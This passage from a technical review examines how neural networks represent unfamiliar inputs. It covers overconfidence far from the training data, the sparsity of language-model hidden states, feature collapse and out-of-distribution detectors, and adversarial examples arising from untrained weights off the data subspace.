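where $L$ is the number of layers, $C_0$ limits how much they can amplify a signal in total, and $C_2$ is another constant. But the second term in the brackets approaches 1 as $L$ grows, and $C_0$ alone already bounds the output for every input of norm at most 1. For very deep networks, the stated bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the output shrinks, and the measurements are better evidence for the mechanism than the theorem.

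If a network's only bias is in the last layer, that bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It reflects the class frequencies of the whole training set only if those examples have the same mix of classes.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial versions of MNIST digits produced larger representations than the originals in every layer, and outputs farther from $f^*$. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search for adversarial examples finds inputs that align with the weights. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Adding scattered extreme pixels to the photographs made its representations larger and its age estimates higher, possibly because the network treated uneven texture as wrinkles.

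These exceptions fit the first four steps of the mechanism. The signal fades because an input overlaps little with the directions a network uses, and an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily have a small overlap.

### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result that seems to contradict the drift towards a constant. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides and computes a linear function plus an offset in each. If we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, it moves outward along a ray and eventually stays in one region. The score of class $k$ is then

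$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k,$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the offset $a_k$ belong to that region. The gap between the two highest scores therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Suppose two classes have slopes $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal offsets. At $\alpha = 1$, the first class has a probability of 0.55. At $\alpha = 10$ it has 0.88, and at $\alpha = 50$ it has 0.99995.

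The theorem holds for almost every starting point $x$, provided that no two classes share the same $v_k$ within a region. It covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU. By contrast, if a classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples, all scores approach zero far from those examples, and the classes become equally likely.

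Pixel values have a fixed range, so a photograph can't move outward forever, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test how far outward an image must go, they multiplied images of random noise by $\alpha$ until a classifier was 99.9 percent confident. The median $\alpha$ was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, and about 99 percent of the images still got a confidence above 95 percent. With $\alpha = 8.1$, clipping sets about 88 percent of the pixel values to the maximum, so the images look strange but are valid inputs.

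The same network can drift towards $f^*$ as photographs become noisier and become extremely confident as inputs become larger, because the drift depends on an input's direction, while the theorem on confidence concerns its size. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so the theorem about shrinking signals has to limit the norm of the input. If we ignore the biases of the middle layers, multiplying the drawing in the earlier example by eight would raise its remaining signal from 1.5 to 12 and the probability of "cat" to above 0.9999.

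The average confidence that Hein and colleagues measured shows how networks respond to more ordinary inputs:

| Test inputs | Trained on MNIST | Trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same data set | 0.991 | 0.949 |
| Clothing (MNIST) or house numbers (CIFAR-10) | 0.654 | 0.800 |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.463 | 0.825 |
| Noise altered to maximize confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial examples | 0.999 | 1.000 |

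Confidence was lower on images of other subjects and on noise, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but close to 1 on inputs found by search. A network that had fully reverted to $f^*$ would have a confidence of about 0.1, whereas the CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 0.8 on house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. A network can therefore drift towards $f^*$ and still be severely overconfident. Unlike the house numbers, the shifted inputs in Kang and colleagues' experiments still belonged to the training classes.

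*Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that both results are correct in their own settings. It notes that softmax outputs are bounded, that normalization layers bound the activations, and that distant high-dimensional inputs can leave little more than the bias to determine the output. The bound on softmax doesn't explain low confidence, since it still allows a probability of 1. The paper adds that drifting to a constant can be more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one.

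Normalization changes how a network behaves far from its training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that infinitely wide networks without normalization can make enormous predictions there for some training sets. A single layer norm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, prevents this. A network with a layer norm is not linear within each region, so the theorem on ReLU classifiers doesn't cover it. Its scores may stay bounded, but they can still differ enough to produce high confidence.

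*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a constant prediction for very distant inputs to tabular foundation models, which are trained to predict entries in tables. But the derivation depends mostly on the assumption that such inputs no longer affect how the model weighs its reference data.

### Sparser states on harder problems

The fading signal depends on low-dimensional weights and representations, and neither requires sparse activity. Jin and colleagues studied sparsity directly in language models. They measured the last hidden state, which is the final layer's representation of the last token in the prompt, using Top-k Energy and related measures. They varied difficulty in four ways:

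- **Harder reasoning.** MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, sparsity rose with the level, with correlations above 0.89 in size for all three measures. Sparsity also rose with difficulty in 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which has finer difficulty scores.
- **More wrong answers.** They expanded multiple-choice questions from 10 options to 15 and then 20. The states became sparser in nearly all of 14 subjects.
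- **Conflicting information.** When a passage contradicted what a model had presumably learned, Top-10% Energy was about 0.05 higher than with a truthful passage.
- **Longer contexts.** They embedded the same questions in backgrounds of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Longer backgrounds produced sparser states, but almost only in the final layers.

All four experiments vary difficulty, which is not the same as unfamiliarity. A famous competition problem is hard but may appear many times in the training text, while an easy sum with unusual numbers may never appear. Researchers rarely know what that text contains. Adding options or background also makes the prompt longer.

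In another experiment, which comes closer to varying unfamiliarity, Jin and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, after different kinds of context. Top-10% Energy averaged 0.672 after a related true sentence, 0.694 after a false one and 0.820 after a single random word. A random word makes the prompt odd without making the question much harder. The random-word prompts were also the shortest, so greater length can't explain why they produced the sparsest states. But a stray word also changes the prompt's format, so this is weak evidence that unfamiliarity itself causes sparsity.

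### What a correlation over five levels means

The high correlation on MATH-500 is based on averages over many problems. Suppose that average Top-10% Energy rises by 0.01 per level, and that individual problems within a level have a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 problems per level, the correlation between level and average would typically be about 0.94, but the correlation over individual problems would be about 0.27. If we picked one problem from each of two neighbouring levels, the harder one would have the sparser state about 56 percent of the time.

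Across individual DeepMath problems, the correlation between difficulty and Top-10% Energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a linear fit on difficulty would explain about 2 and 7 percent of the variation. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was −0.09. Jin and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-117}$ for the trend in Qwen2.5-7B, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such values. The trend is real but weak, and they acknowledge that it is noisy on individual examples.

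They nevertheless used the measure to choose worked examples for each problem's prompt, picking examples whose sparsity matched the problem's. Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6 percent on MATH-500 with these examples, compared with 75.2 percent using an existing selection method. The difference is seven problems out of 500, too few to show that the measure is useful for single inputs.

### Do familiar inputs get denser states?

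Jin and colleagues suggest that training gives familiar inputs dense representations and leaves unfamiliar ones sparse. To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on an artificial set of facts, each linking two entities by a relation. Some facts followed from others by rules, such as "if $x$ has relation 1 to $y$, and $y$ has relation 2 to $z$, then $x$ has relation 3 to $z$". The researchers left some of these deducible facts out of the training data, so the models had to combine rules in unfamiliar ways to predict them.

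In the largest model, the states for training facts first became more concentrated and then spread out again. Their Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 at the start to a peak of about 0.318 at step 1,300, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000. A long vector of independent Gaussian noise has a Top-5% Energy of about 0.28, so these states began and ended about as concentrated as noise.

The states for unfamiliar facts spread out too. The table gives the largest model's Top-10% Energy, in percent, during the second phase:

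| Training step | Training facts | Held-out facts, longer rules | Held-out facts, shorter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 46.44 | 46.72 | 47.04 |
| 2,000 | 46.11 | 46.39 | 46.70 |
| 2,500 | 45.67 | 45.86 | 46.22 |

Familiar facts had slightly denser states throughout, by at most 0.6 points. But all three groups spread out by about the same amount, from 0.77 to 0.86 points, so the spreading over this period was not specific to familiar inputs. Neither group of held-out facts was in the training data, and shorter rules were harder because several answers often fitted, so the difference between these two groups reflects ambiguity rather than unfamiliarity. The smaller models showed no consistent ordering.

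The accompanying theory doesn't resolve this. It concerns the average absolute activation, not Top-k Energy, and halving every activation halves the average but leaves Top-k Energy unchanged. The theory attributes the early phase to weight decay, but the researchers trained the toy models without it. It attributes the later rise in average activation to training examples that the model hasn't learned well, whereas the researchers attribute the spreading to inputs that the model has mastered.

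### Coordinates and very large activations

As with the rotated one-hot vectors, Top-k Energy depends on the choice of coordinates, so a sparser hidden state doesn't necessarily have fewer active features. A few very large coordinates can also dominate the measure. Suppose a state has 1,000 coordinates, one with a value of 30 and the rest with a value of 1. The squares sum to 900 + 999 = 1,899, and the largest 100 coordinates account for 999 of that, so Top-10% Energy is 0.53. If the 999 small coordinates fall to 0.5, Top-10% Energy rises to 0.80. The state looks much sparser by this measure, although the same coordinates are active and the small ones are still equal.

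This may be linked to the fading signal. If a language model's hidden state contains a few large values that hardly depend on the input, a weaker signal from the input would shrink the other coordinates and raise Top-k Energy. The random-word prompts fit this explanation, because their sum of absolute activations was also lower, at about 3,700 compared with 5,100 after a related sentence. But fewer active coordinates could also lower that sum. Removing the largest coordinates from every state and measuring the sparsity of the rest could distinguish the two explanations. If the signal is merely fading, harder inputs should no longer look sparser.

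## When does compression make an unfamiliar input look familiar?

Compression can give an unfamiliar input an ordinary representation if the input differs from familiar ones only in ways that the network discards. By contrast, when an unfamiliar input's signal fades inside the network, its representation is unusually weak.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of $x_1$ apart from occasional errors. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to explain why a good classifier can be bad at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The best classifier needs only $x_1$, so a network can compress the input to $h = x_1$. The inputs (1, 0.3) and (1, 1000) then both have the representation $h = 1$, although the second is about a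 thousand standard deviations from the training data. Every later layer computes a function of $h$, so it treats the two inputs identically, as does any detector that uses only $h$.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what $x_2$ means. A value of 1,000 should be flagged if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the network is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data could be the same in both cases, so they can't determine which response is right.

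Sparse activity hides changes in $x_2$ less completely than missing weights do. If no weight connects $x_2$ to the network, no change in $x_2$ can have an effect. If the weights exist but every neuron that responds to $x_2$ is off, small changes in $x_2$ do nothing, but a large change may switch some of these neurons on.

### Feature collapse

van Amersfoort and colleagues call this problem *feature collapse*. They encountered it while building a classifier that measures uncertainty by distance. Each class has a centre in the space of representations, and an input far from every centre counts as unfamiliar. Training pulls familiar images towards their centres, but it doesn't determine where unfamiliar images go.

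To keep the network sensitive to its input, they added a penalty to the loss,

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\|_2^2 - 1\right)^2,$$

where $K_c$ is close to 1 when the input's representation is near the centre of class $c$ and close to 0 when it is far away. The penalty discourages gradients that are too small as well as gradients that are too large.

The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on whether it could tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The test was scored by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.2 to 93.2 percent. An ordinary softmax classifier, which doesn't measure distances, scored 0.906, so the distance-based classifier beat it only with the penalty.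 For a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, a weak penalty raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 0.932.

It isn't clear why the penalty works. It controls only the length of one gradient, so the function can still be flat in every perpendicular direction. If the penalized quantity were $x_1$ in the example above, its gradient would be (1, 0) everywhere and the penalty would be zero, yet (1, 1000) would still look like (1, 0.3). Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation speculative.

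*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) proposes a constraint that covers all directions. For a representation $\phi$ and any two inputs, it amounts to

$$L_1\|x-x'\| \;\leq\; \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \;\leq\; L_2\|x-x'\|.$$

The upper limit keeps the representation smooth, and the lower limit prevents collapse. But no continuous function can meet the lower limit for every pair of images if the representation has fewer coordinates than the images. The network could still meet it for images on the data manifold, but unfamiliar inputs may lie off it.

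In practice, networks meet such constraints only approximately. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes one technique, *spectral normalization*, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. In a residual layer, which computes $x + g(x)$, this can also prevent collapse. If $g$ multiplies every distance by at most $c < 1$, the layer keeps every distance at least $1-c$ times its original size.

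According to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), feature collapse makes it impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level representations. This is true only of complete collapse. The CIFAR-10 network had collapsed only partially, since its AUROC without any penalty was 0.861, far better than guessing.

### Ignoring differences that matter

Networks can also ignore differences that change the correct label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish this error from responding to changes that don't matter. On MNIST and ImageNet, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy loss.

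Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same sign in the training data, and that people judge the class by $x_2$. A network that uses only $x_1$ can bring its loss close to zero, so a low loss doesn't require using $x_2$. Flipping the sign of $x_2$ alone then changes the class people see but not the network's output.

Training a network to ignore small perturbations can make it more likely to treat an unfamiliar input as familiar. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) reports that classifiers trained this way were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to input changes that alter the true label but not the prediction.

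### The tunnel effect

In deep image classifiers, much of the compression happens in layers that add little accuracy. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) located these layers with *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers trained on a layer's representations while the network stays fixed. They define the *tunnel* as the layers after the point where a probe reaches 95 percent of the network's final accuracy. The table shows where the tunnel began, and where it would begin with a 98 percent threshold.

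| Network | Training data | Layers | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 19 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 19 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 34 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 34 | 29 | 30 |

The tunnel is long in VGG-19, but in ResNet-34 its length depends on the threshold and the number of classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the fully connected network deeper, the tunnel still began at the fourth layer, so all the added layers became part of the tunnel.

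Rank here is the number of singular values of the covariance matrix that are larger than a thousandth of the largest one. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell to about the number of classes, as in neural collapse. In VGG-19, it began to fall within the first 75 training steps. The rank in ResNet-34 was higher and rose sharply at layer 29.

"The Tunnel Effect" tests how a network's tunnel, the later layers where the rank of its representations falls, affects unfamiliar data. Networks were trained on CIFAR-10, and then probes were trained on their layers to distinguish ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer before the tunnel and fell along with the rank inside it. In another experiment, a VGG-19 was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. Its accuracy on the first five dropped from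 92 to about 51 percent. A new linear classifier for those classes reached 74.4 percent when attached before the tunnel, but only 56.1 percent when attached after it.

These experiments test *transfer*, which is whether a new classifier can tell the new classes apart. Detecting that an input is unfamiliar is a different task. If a network trained on animals mapped all trucks and ships to a single point far from every animal, they would be easy to detect as unfamiliar, but no classifier trained on that representation could tell trucks from ships. Poor transfer from late layers is therefore not direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs look familiar there.

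### Predicting poor transfer from familiar data

If compression harms transfer, measuring it on familiar images might reveal which networks will transfer badly. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tested this with measures based on how easily a linear classifier can separate the classes. Let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of random directions onto which one can project the representations and still have at least an even chance of separating the classes. For $P$ classes,

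$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension of each class's cloud of points, and $R_{\text{eff}}$ is its effective radius. Both give more weight to points that matter for separating classes. The *utility*, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 0 when each class collapses to a point.

Chou and colleagues trained networks of several architectures on CIFAR-10 with many settings. Test accuracy was always between 88 and 95 percent, but probe accuracy on new classes varied much more. Networks with lower effective dimension and lower utility on CIFAR-10 tended to do worse on the new classes. By the formula, though, a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. This fits an earlier finding by Ansuini and colleagues that networks with lower-dimensional last layers made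 fewer errors on new images of familiar classes.

One study compared two published versions of each of 20 ImageNet classifiers, the newer of which always had higher ImageNet accuracy. In a typical case, a small network called RegNet_Y 1.6GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 78.0 to 80.9 percent, while effective dimension fell from 11.1 to 8.6 and probe accuracy on types of aircraft fell from 42.8 to 25.9 percent. For the 14 architectures listed with a clear prediction, choosing by the geometric measures identified the better version in 92 of 126 comparisons, while choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right in about 40.

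However, eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family, which accounts for 58 of the 92 correct predictions. Only 5 of the 18 predictions for the two largest vision transformers were correct. The two versions were also trained with different recipes, which may have changed dimension and transfer independently. When Chou and colleagues tested networks on corrupted images of familiar classes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The link therefore applies to new classes but not to every kind of unfamiliar input.

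### Networks trained on a single domain

A network trained only on microscope images of colon tissue can do its task without representing that its inputs are microscope images. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that the network will therefore lose the features needed to distinguish a photograph of a street from a microscope image.

If an input consists of independent domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, compression can remove all information about the domain. Among representations $z$ that keep everything relevant to the label, the best one minimizes the information bottleneck objective, $I(x_d x_y; z) - \beta I(z;y)$. Information about $x_d$ raises the first term without helping to predict the label, so the best representation has $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

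The theorem has limited bearing on unfamiliar inputs, because ordinary training doesn't minimize this objective and mutual information depends only on inputs that occur in the training distribution. Suppose that $x_2$ is never larger than 10 in training. If a network computes $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 10)$, its output contains no information about $x_2$ on the training data, but it still responds strongly to (1, 1000). An explanation of failures on unfamiliar inputs must also show why training would remove this unused response.

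Weight decay can make a linear model ignore input directions that don't help it classify. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) models each input as $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The representation is $Ax$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ increases the weight penalty without helping classification, so the best $A$ ignores those directions and any change of domain along them. This holds only if the variation along $a$ is independent of the variation in other directions. If the same glare brightened two pixels and only one of them carried the label, subtracting the other would remove the glare, so the network would have a reason to keep both.

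The 2025 study measured the problem on 11 single-domain data sets, including satellite images, food and playing cards. The researchers left out about a third of the classes in each set during training, then tested detectors on these held-out classes and on eight image collections from other domains. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on colon tissue. Each number is the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar ones.

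| Detector | Held-out tissue types | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 59.1 | 53.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8 | 12.5 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 40.0 | 13.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in DINOv2 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 41.5 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate for handwritten digits as 53 percent, but the detailed results give 38.2 percent for digits and 53.0 percent as the average over all eight collections.

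The first three detectors use the same trained network, so the representation must still have contained much of the information that softmax confidence missed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that poor detection doesn't prove the representation has lost the information.

### Directions that shrink without disappearing

*Mahalanobis distance* measures the shift along each direction relative to how much familiar data vary in that direction. It can therefore detect shifts along directions that a network has nearly removed. Suppose that familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction and an unfamiliar input is shifted by 10. If a layer multiplies this direction by $c$, it shrinks the shift and the familiar variation equally, so their ratio stays the same. In practice, detectors add a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.01, the direction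 contributes the following amounts:

| Factor $c$ | Squared ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average familiar input contributes less than 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. At $c = 0.1$, the unfamiliar input's ordinary distance is only 1, but it still stands out clearly by the Mahalanobis measure. At $c = 0.01$, it no longer stands out by that measure.

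Measurements in the 2026 study suggest that real networks are often in the intermediate range. For six of eight data sets, the effective rank of the representations ($e^S$) was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. Even so, in 28 of 30 training runs on these six sets, unfamiliar inputs had more energy outside the main directions than familiar ones did. Averaged over all eight sets, the false-alarm rate for other domains was 25.6 percent with Mahalanobis distance and 51.3 percent with softmax confidence.

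### Restoring the missing features

The simplest remedy is to use a second network. Yang and colleagues used DINOv2, an image model trained without labels on a wide range of pictures, to reject images from the wrong domain, then passed the rest to a detector based on the specialized network. This worked poorly for photographs of rocks because outliers in the training set, such as a marble countertop, made the DINOv2 filter accept too many images.

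*Teacher-guided training*, the method from the 2026 study, needs DINOv2 only during training. It takes DINOv2's representations, removes the directions that separate the class averages, and trains the specialized network to predict what remains while it learns to classify. For ResNet-50 with Mahalanobis distance, this lowered the false-alarm rate from 25.6 to 13.9 percent for other domains and from 70.1 to 59.1 percent for held-out classes.

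The new method also raised the effective rank, for example from 5.2 to 12.1 on colon tissue. But it adds knowledge of other domains along with the extra directions, so we can't tell how much the rank itself helped. The results on rock photographs suggest high rank isn't enough. Their effective rank was already about 62 times the number of classes without the new method. Yet in the 2025 study, the nearest-neighbour detector had a false-alarm rate of 61.8 percent for other domains. The rock set is also small, with about 1,500 training images.

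Another option is to take the representation from an earlier layer. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) use measures of neural collapse to find a layer that is still sensitive to the input, then fit a probabilistic model to its representations. They report that this matches or beats methods that require a different training procedure.

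### Sparse features as detectors

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders at several layers of an ImageNet classifier, including earlier ones, to compare an image's sparse code with the average code of its predicted class. For a vision transformer, the average AUROC on images of unfamiliar subjects was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. For a ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.896 and 0.893.

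In a two-dimensional plot of the transformer's codes, corrupted photographs largely overlapped with ordinary ones in the last layer but were easier to separate in layers 4 and 7. Textures were easiest to detect in earlier layers, but ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, was easiest to detect in the last. Adding earlier layers improved a nearest-neighbour detector that used raw activations even more than it improved detection with the sparse codes, so sparsity explains at most part of the improvement.

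*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) applied an autoencoder to the final image representation of a vision transformer. The autoencoder rewrites the representation's 768 numbers using 128 active entries from a dictionary of 7,680. When the classifier labelled an unfamiliar plant photograph "plant pot", the photograph typically activated the same entries as real plant pots, but more weakly and more evenly. This suggests that the classifier confuses the two because they share features, even though their representations still differ.

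The detector compares how activity is distributed over the predicted class's main entries. It first scales these activities to sum to 1, so halving all of them would not change the score. With a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 41.0 percent of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 43.4 percent for the best alternative. On a different transformer, it did worse than the best alternative, accepting 44.0 percent compared with 41.4 percent. The autoencoder forces exactly 128 entries to be active for every image, so we can't tell from these results whether unfamiliar images naturally activate fewer features.

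### When do tight clusters help?

Neural collapse can make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect because tight clusters leave more empty space between them. Suppose two class centres are 2 units apart and an unfamiliar image lands halfway between them. If each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5, the image is 2 standard deviations from either centre and could be an unusual member of one of the classes. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the image is 20 standard deviations away. A fading signal would help here because it moves unfamiliar inputs away from the clusters.

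*NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of neural collapse to build a detector, and reports state-of-the-art results on small and large benchmarks with several architectures. But Yang and colleagues found that another detector inspired by neural collapse did much worse than Mahalanobis distance on their single-domain data. Its false-alarm rate for other domains was 44.8 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for Mahalanobis distance.

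One argument is that standard benchmarks hide cases where compression makes an unfamiliar input look familiar, because training sets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already cover many visual domains. The directions that separate their classes therefore also carry information about the domain, whereas the directions that separate classes in a set of tissue images carry hardly any.

The clearest evidence comes from a 2025 study that applied a nearest-neighbour detector to DINOv2 as published, and again after further training on each single-domain set. Averaged over ten sets, the share of images from held-out classes that the detector mistook for familiar fell from 79.7 to 61.9 percent, while the share from other domains rose from 0.9 to 25.4 percent. Learning the classes helped the network notice new classes of the same kind, which differ from the old ones in much the same ways as the old ones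 differ from each other, but made it worse at noticing images that differed in ways that had been irrelevant during training.

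## Does the low dimension of natural data explain adversarial examples?

A network can ignore changes to its input that should matter, which is called feature collapse, or respond strongly to changes that shouldn't matter, as it does with adversarial examples. A popular explanation for both failures is that natural images vary in few directions, so the training data don't determine how a network responds to changes in the other directions.

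### Weights that training leaves unchanged

In images of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge of the image are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the input value it multiplies, so a weight attached to such a pixel receives no gradient and keeps its random initial value. The weight has no effect on the output for training images, but it does when someone brightens the pixel.

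The same is true of directions that combine many pixels. Consider a linear classifier $f(x) = w\cdot x$ that predicts a label $y = \pm 1$ from the sign of its output. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, the gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_w = -\frac{y}{1+e^{yf(x)}}\,x,$$

which is a multiple of $x$. If all training inputs lie in a subspace $P$, every gradient lies in $P$ too. Training then changes only the component of $w$ inside $P$, and the component outside it, $w_\perp$, keeps its initial value.

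Suppose the classifier has 3,072 inputs, the data lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, and the initial weights have variance 1/3,072. Then $w_\perp$ has 3,052 independent components and a squared norm of about 3,052/3,072, or 0.99. Moving an image a distance $t$ against $w_\perp$ lowers the output by about $t$, so a perturbation of norm about 1 cancels an output of 1. By comparison, an image whose colour values have a root mean square of 0.5 has a norm of about 28. Changing every colour value by about 5.8/255, up or down depending on the sign of the matching entry of $w_\perp$, would also cancel an output of 1, and is within the usual limit of 8/255. A random perturbation of norm 1 would typically change the output by only about 0.02.

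The same perturbation works on every image with an output of 1, because $w_\perp$ doesn't depend on the image. But a larger output needs a larger perturbation. A classifier that is 99.99 percent confident has an output of 9.2, so the perturbation needs a norm of about 9.

### Two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to networks with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

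$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x).$$

They keep the output weights $u_i$ fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ and train only the $w_i$. The gradient for each $w_i$ is again a combination of training inputs, so the component of $w_i$ outside $P$, written $\hat w_i$, stays at its initial value.

If $k$ neurons are active at $x$, the part of the output's gradient outside $P$ is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over those neurons. These terms are independent random vectors, so their sum has norm about $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\ell$ is the number of dimensions outside $P$. With half the neurons active and the dimensions from the linear example, the norm is about 0.70. Melamed and colleagues prove that the norm is almost certainly at least 0.50.

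A large gradient suggests that a small perturbation can flip the label, but doesn't guarantee it, because neurons may switch on or off along the way. They therefore construct a perturbation that deals with this. For an input with a positive output, it raises the input to neurons with negative output weights and doesn't raise the input to the others. Its norm is at most

$$8\sqrt2\; N(x)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

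where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that push against the current label.

At realistic sizes, this theorem guarantees very little. It requires $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most 8 hidden neurons for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the label, the bound permits a perturbation of norm 45 for an output of 1, which is larger than the norm of the image. An estimate from the gradient suggests that a norm of about 1.4 would be enough, but this is not proven.

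The argument also suggests weight decay as a remedy. Weight decay multiplies each unused weight $\hat w_i$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, and no gradient from the data restores it. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.0005$ and 50,000 steps, each unused weight would shrink to about 8 percent of its initial size, and the perturbation in the linear example would have to grow from 1 to about 12. Starting with smaller weights has the same effect. Both are also among the conditions that favour low-rank weight matrices, so here compression should make a network more robust.

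Melamed and colleagues tested this by training three-layer networks on MNIST digits that they had projected onto 32 dimensions. When they made the initial first-layer weights smaller, perturbations outside the data subspace had to be larger to change the classification. The size needed within the subspace hardly changed. Because they changed the initial weights directly, this is good evidence that weights left over from initialization cause some adversarial examples when the data lie exactly in a subspace.

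Natural images don't lie exactly in a low-dimensional linear subspace. According to the same paper, 98 directions hold 90 percent of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 hold 95 percent, which leaves a little variance in many others. A curved manifold can also extend into every direction of the input space, as the one-dimensional curve with 200 uncorrelated coordinates does, and then every component of the weights receives some gradient. But the gradients are small in directions with little variance, so the weights there may stay near their initial values for a long time. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

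### How many directions lead off the data?

The *codimension* of a manifold is the number of dimensions of the surrounding space minus its own. A 20-dimensional manifold of images with 3,072 pixel values each has codimension 3,052. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that high codimension is a major reason why adversarial examples are so common. To withstand every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$, a classifier has to be right throughout a tube of radius $\epsilon$ around the manifold. This tube has as many dimensions as the input space, even when the manifold has only a few.

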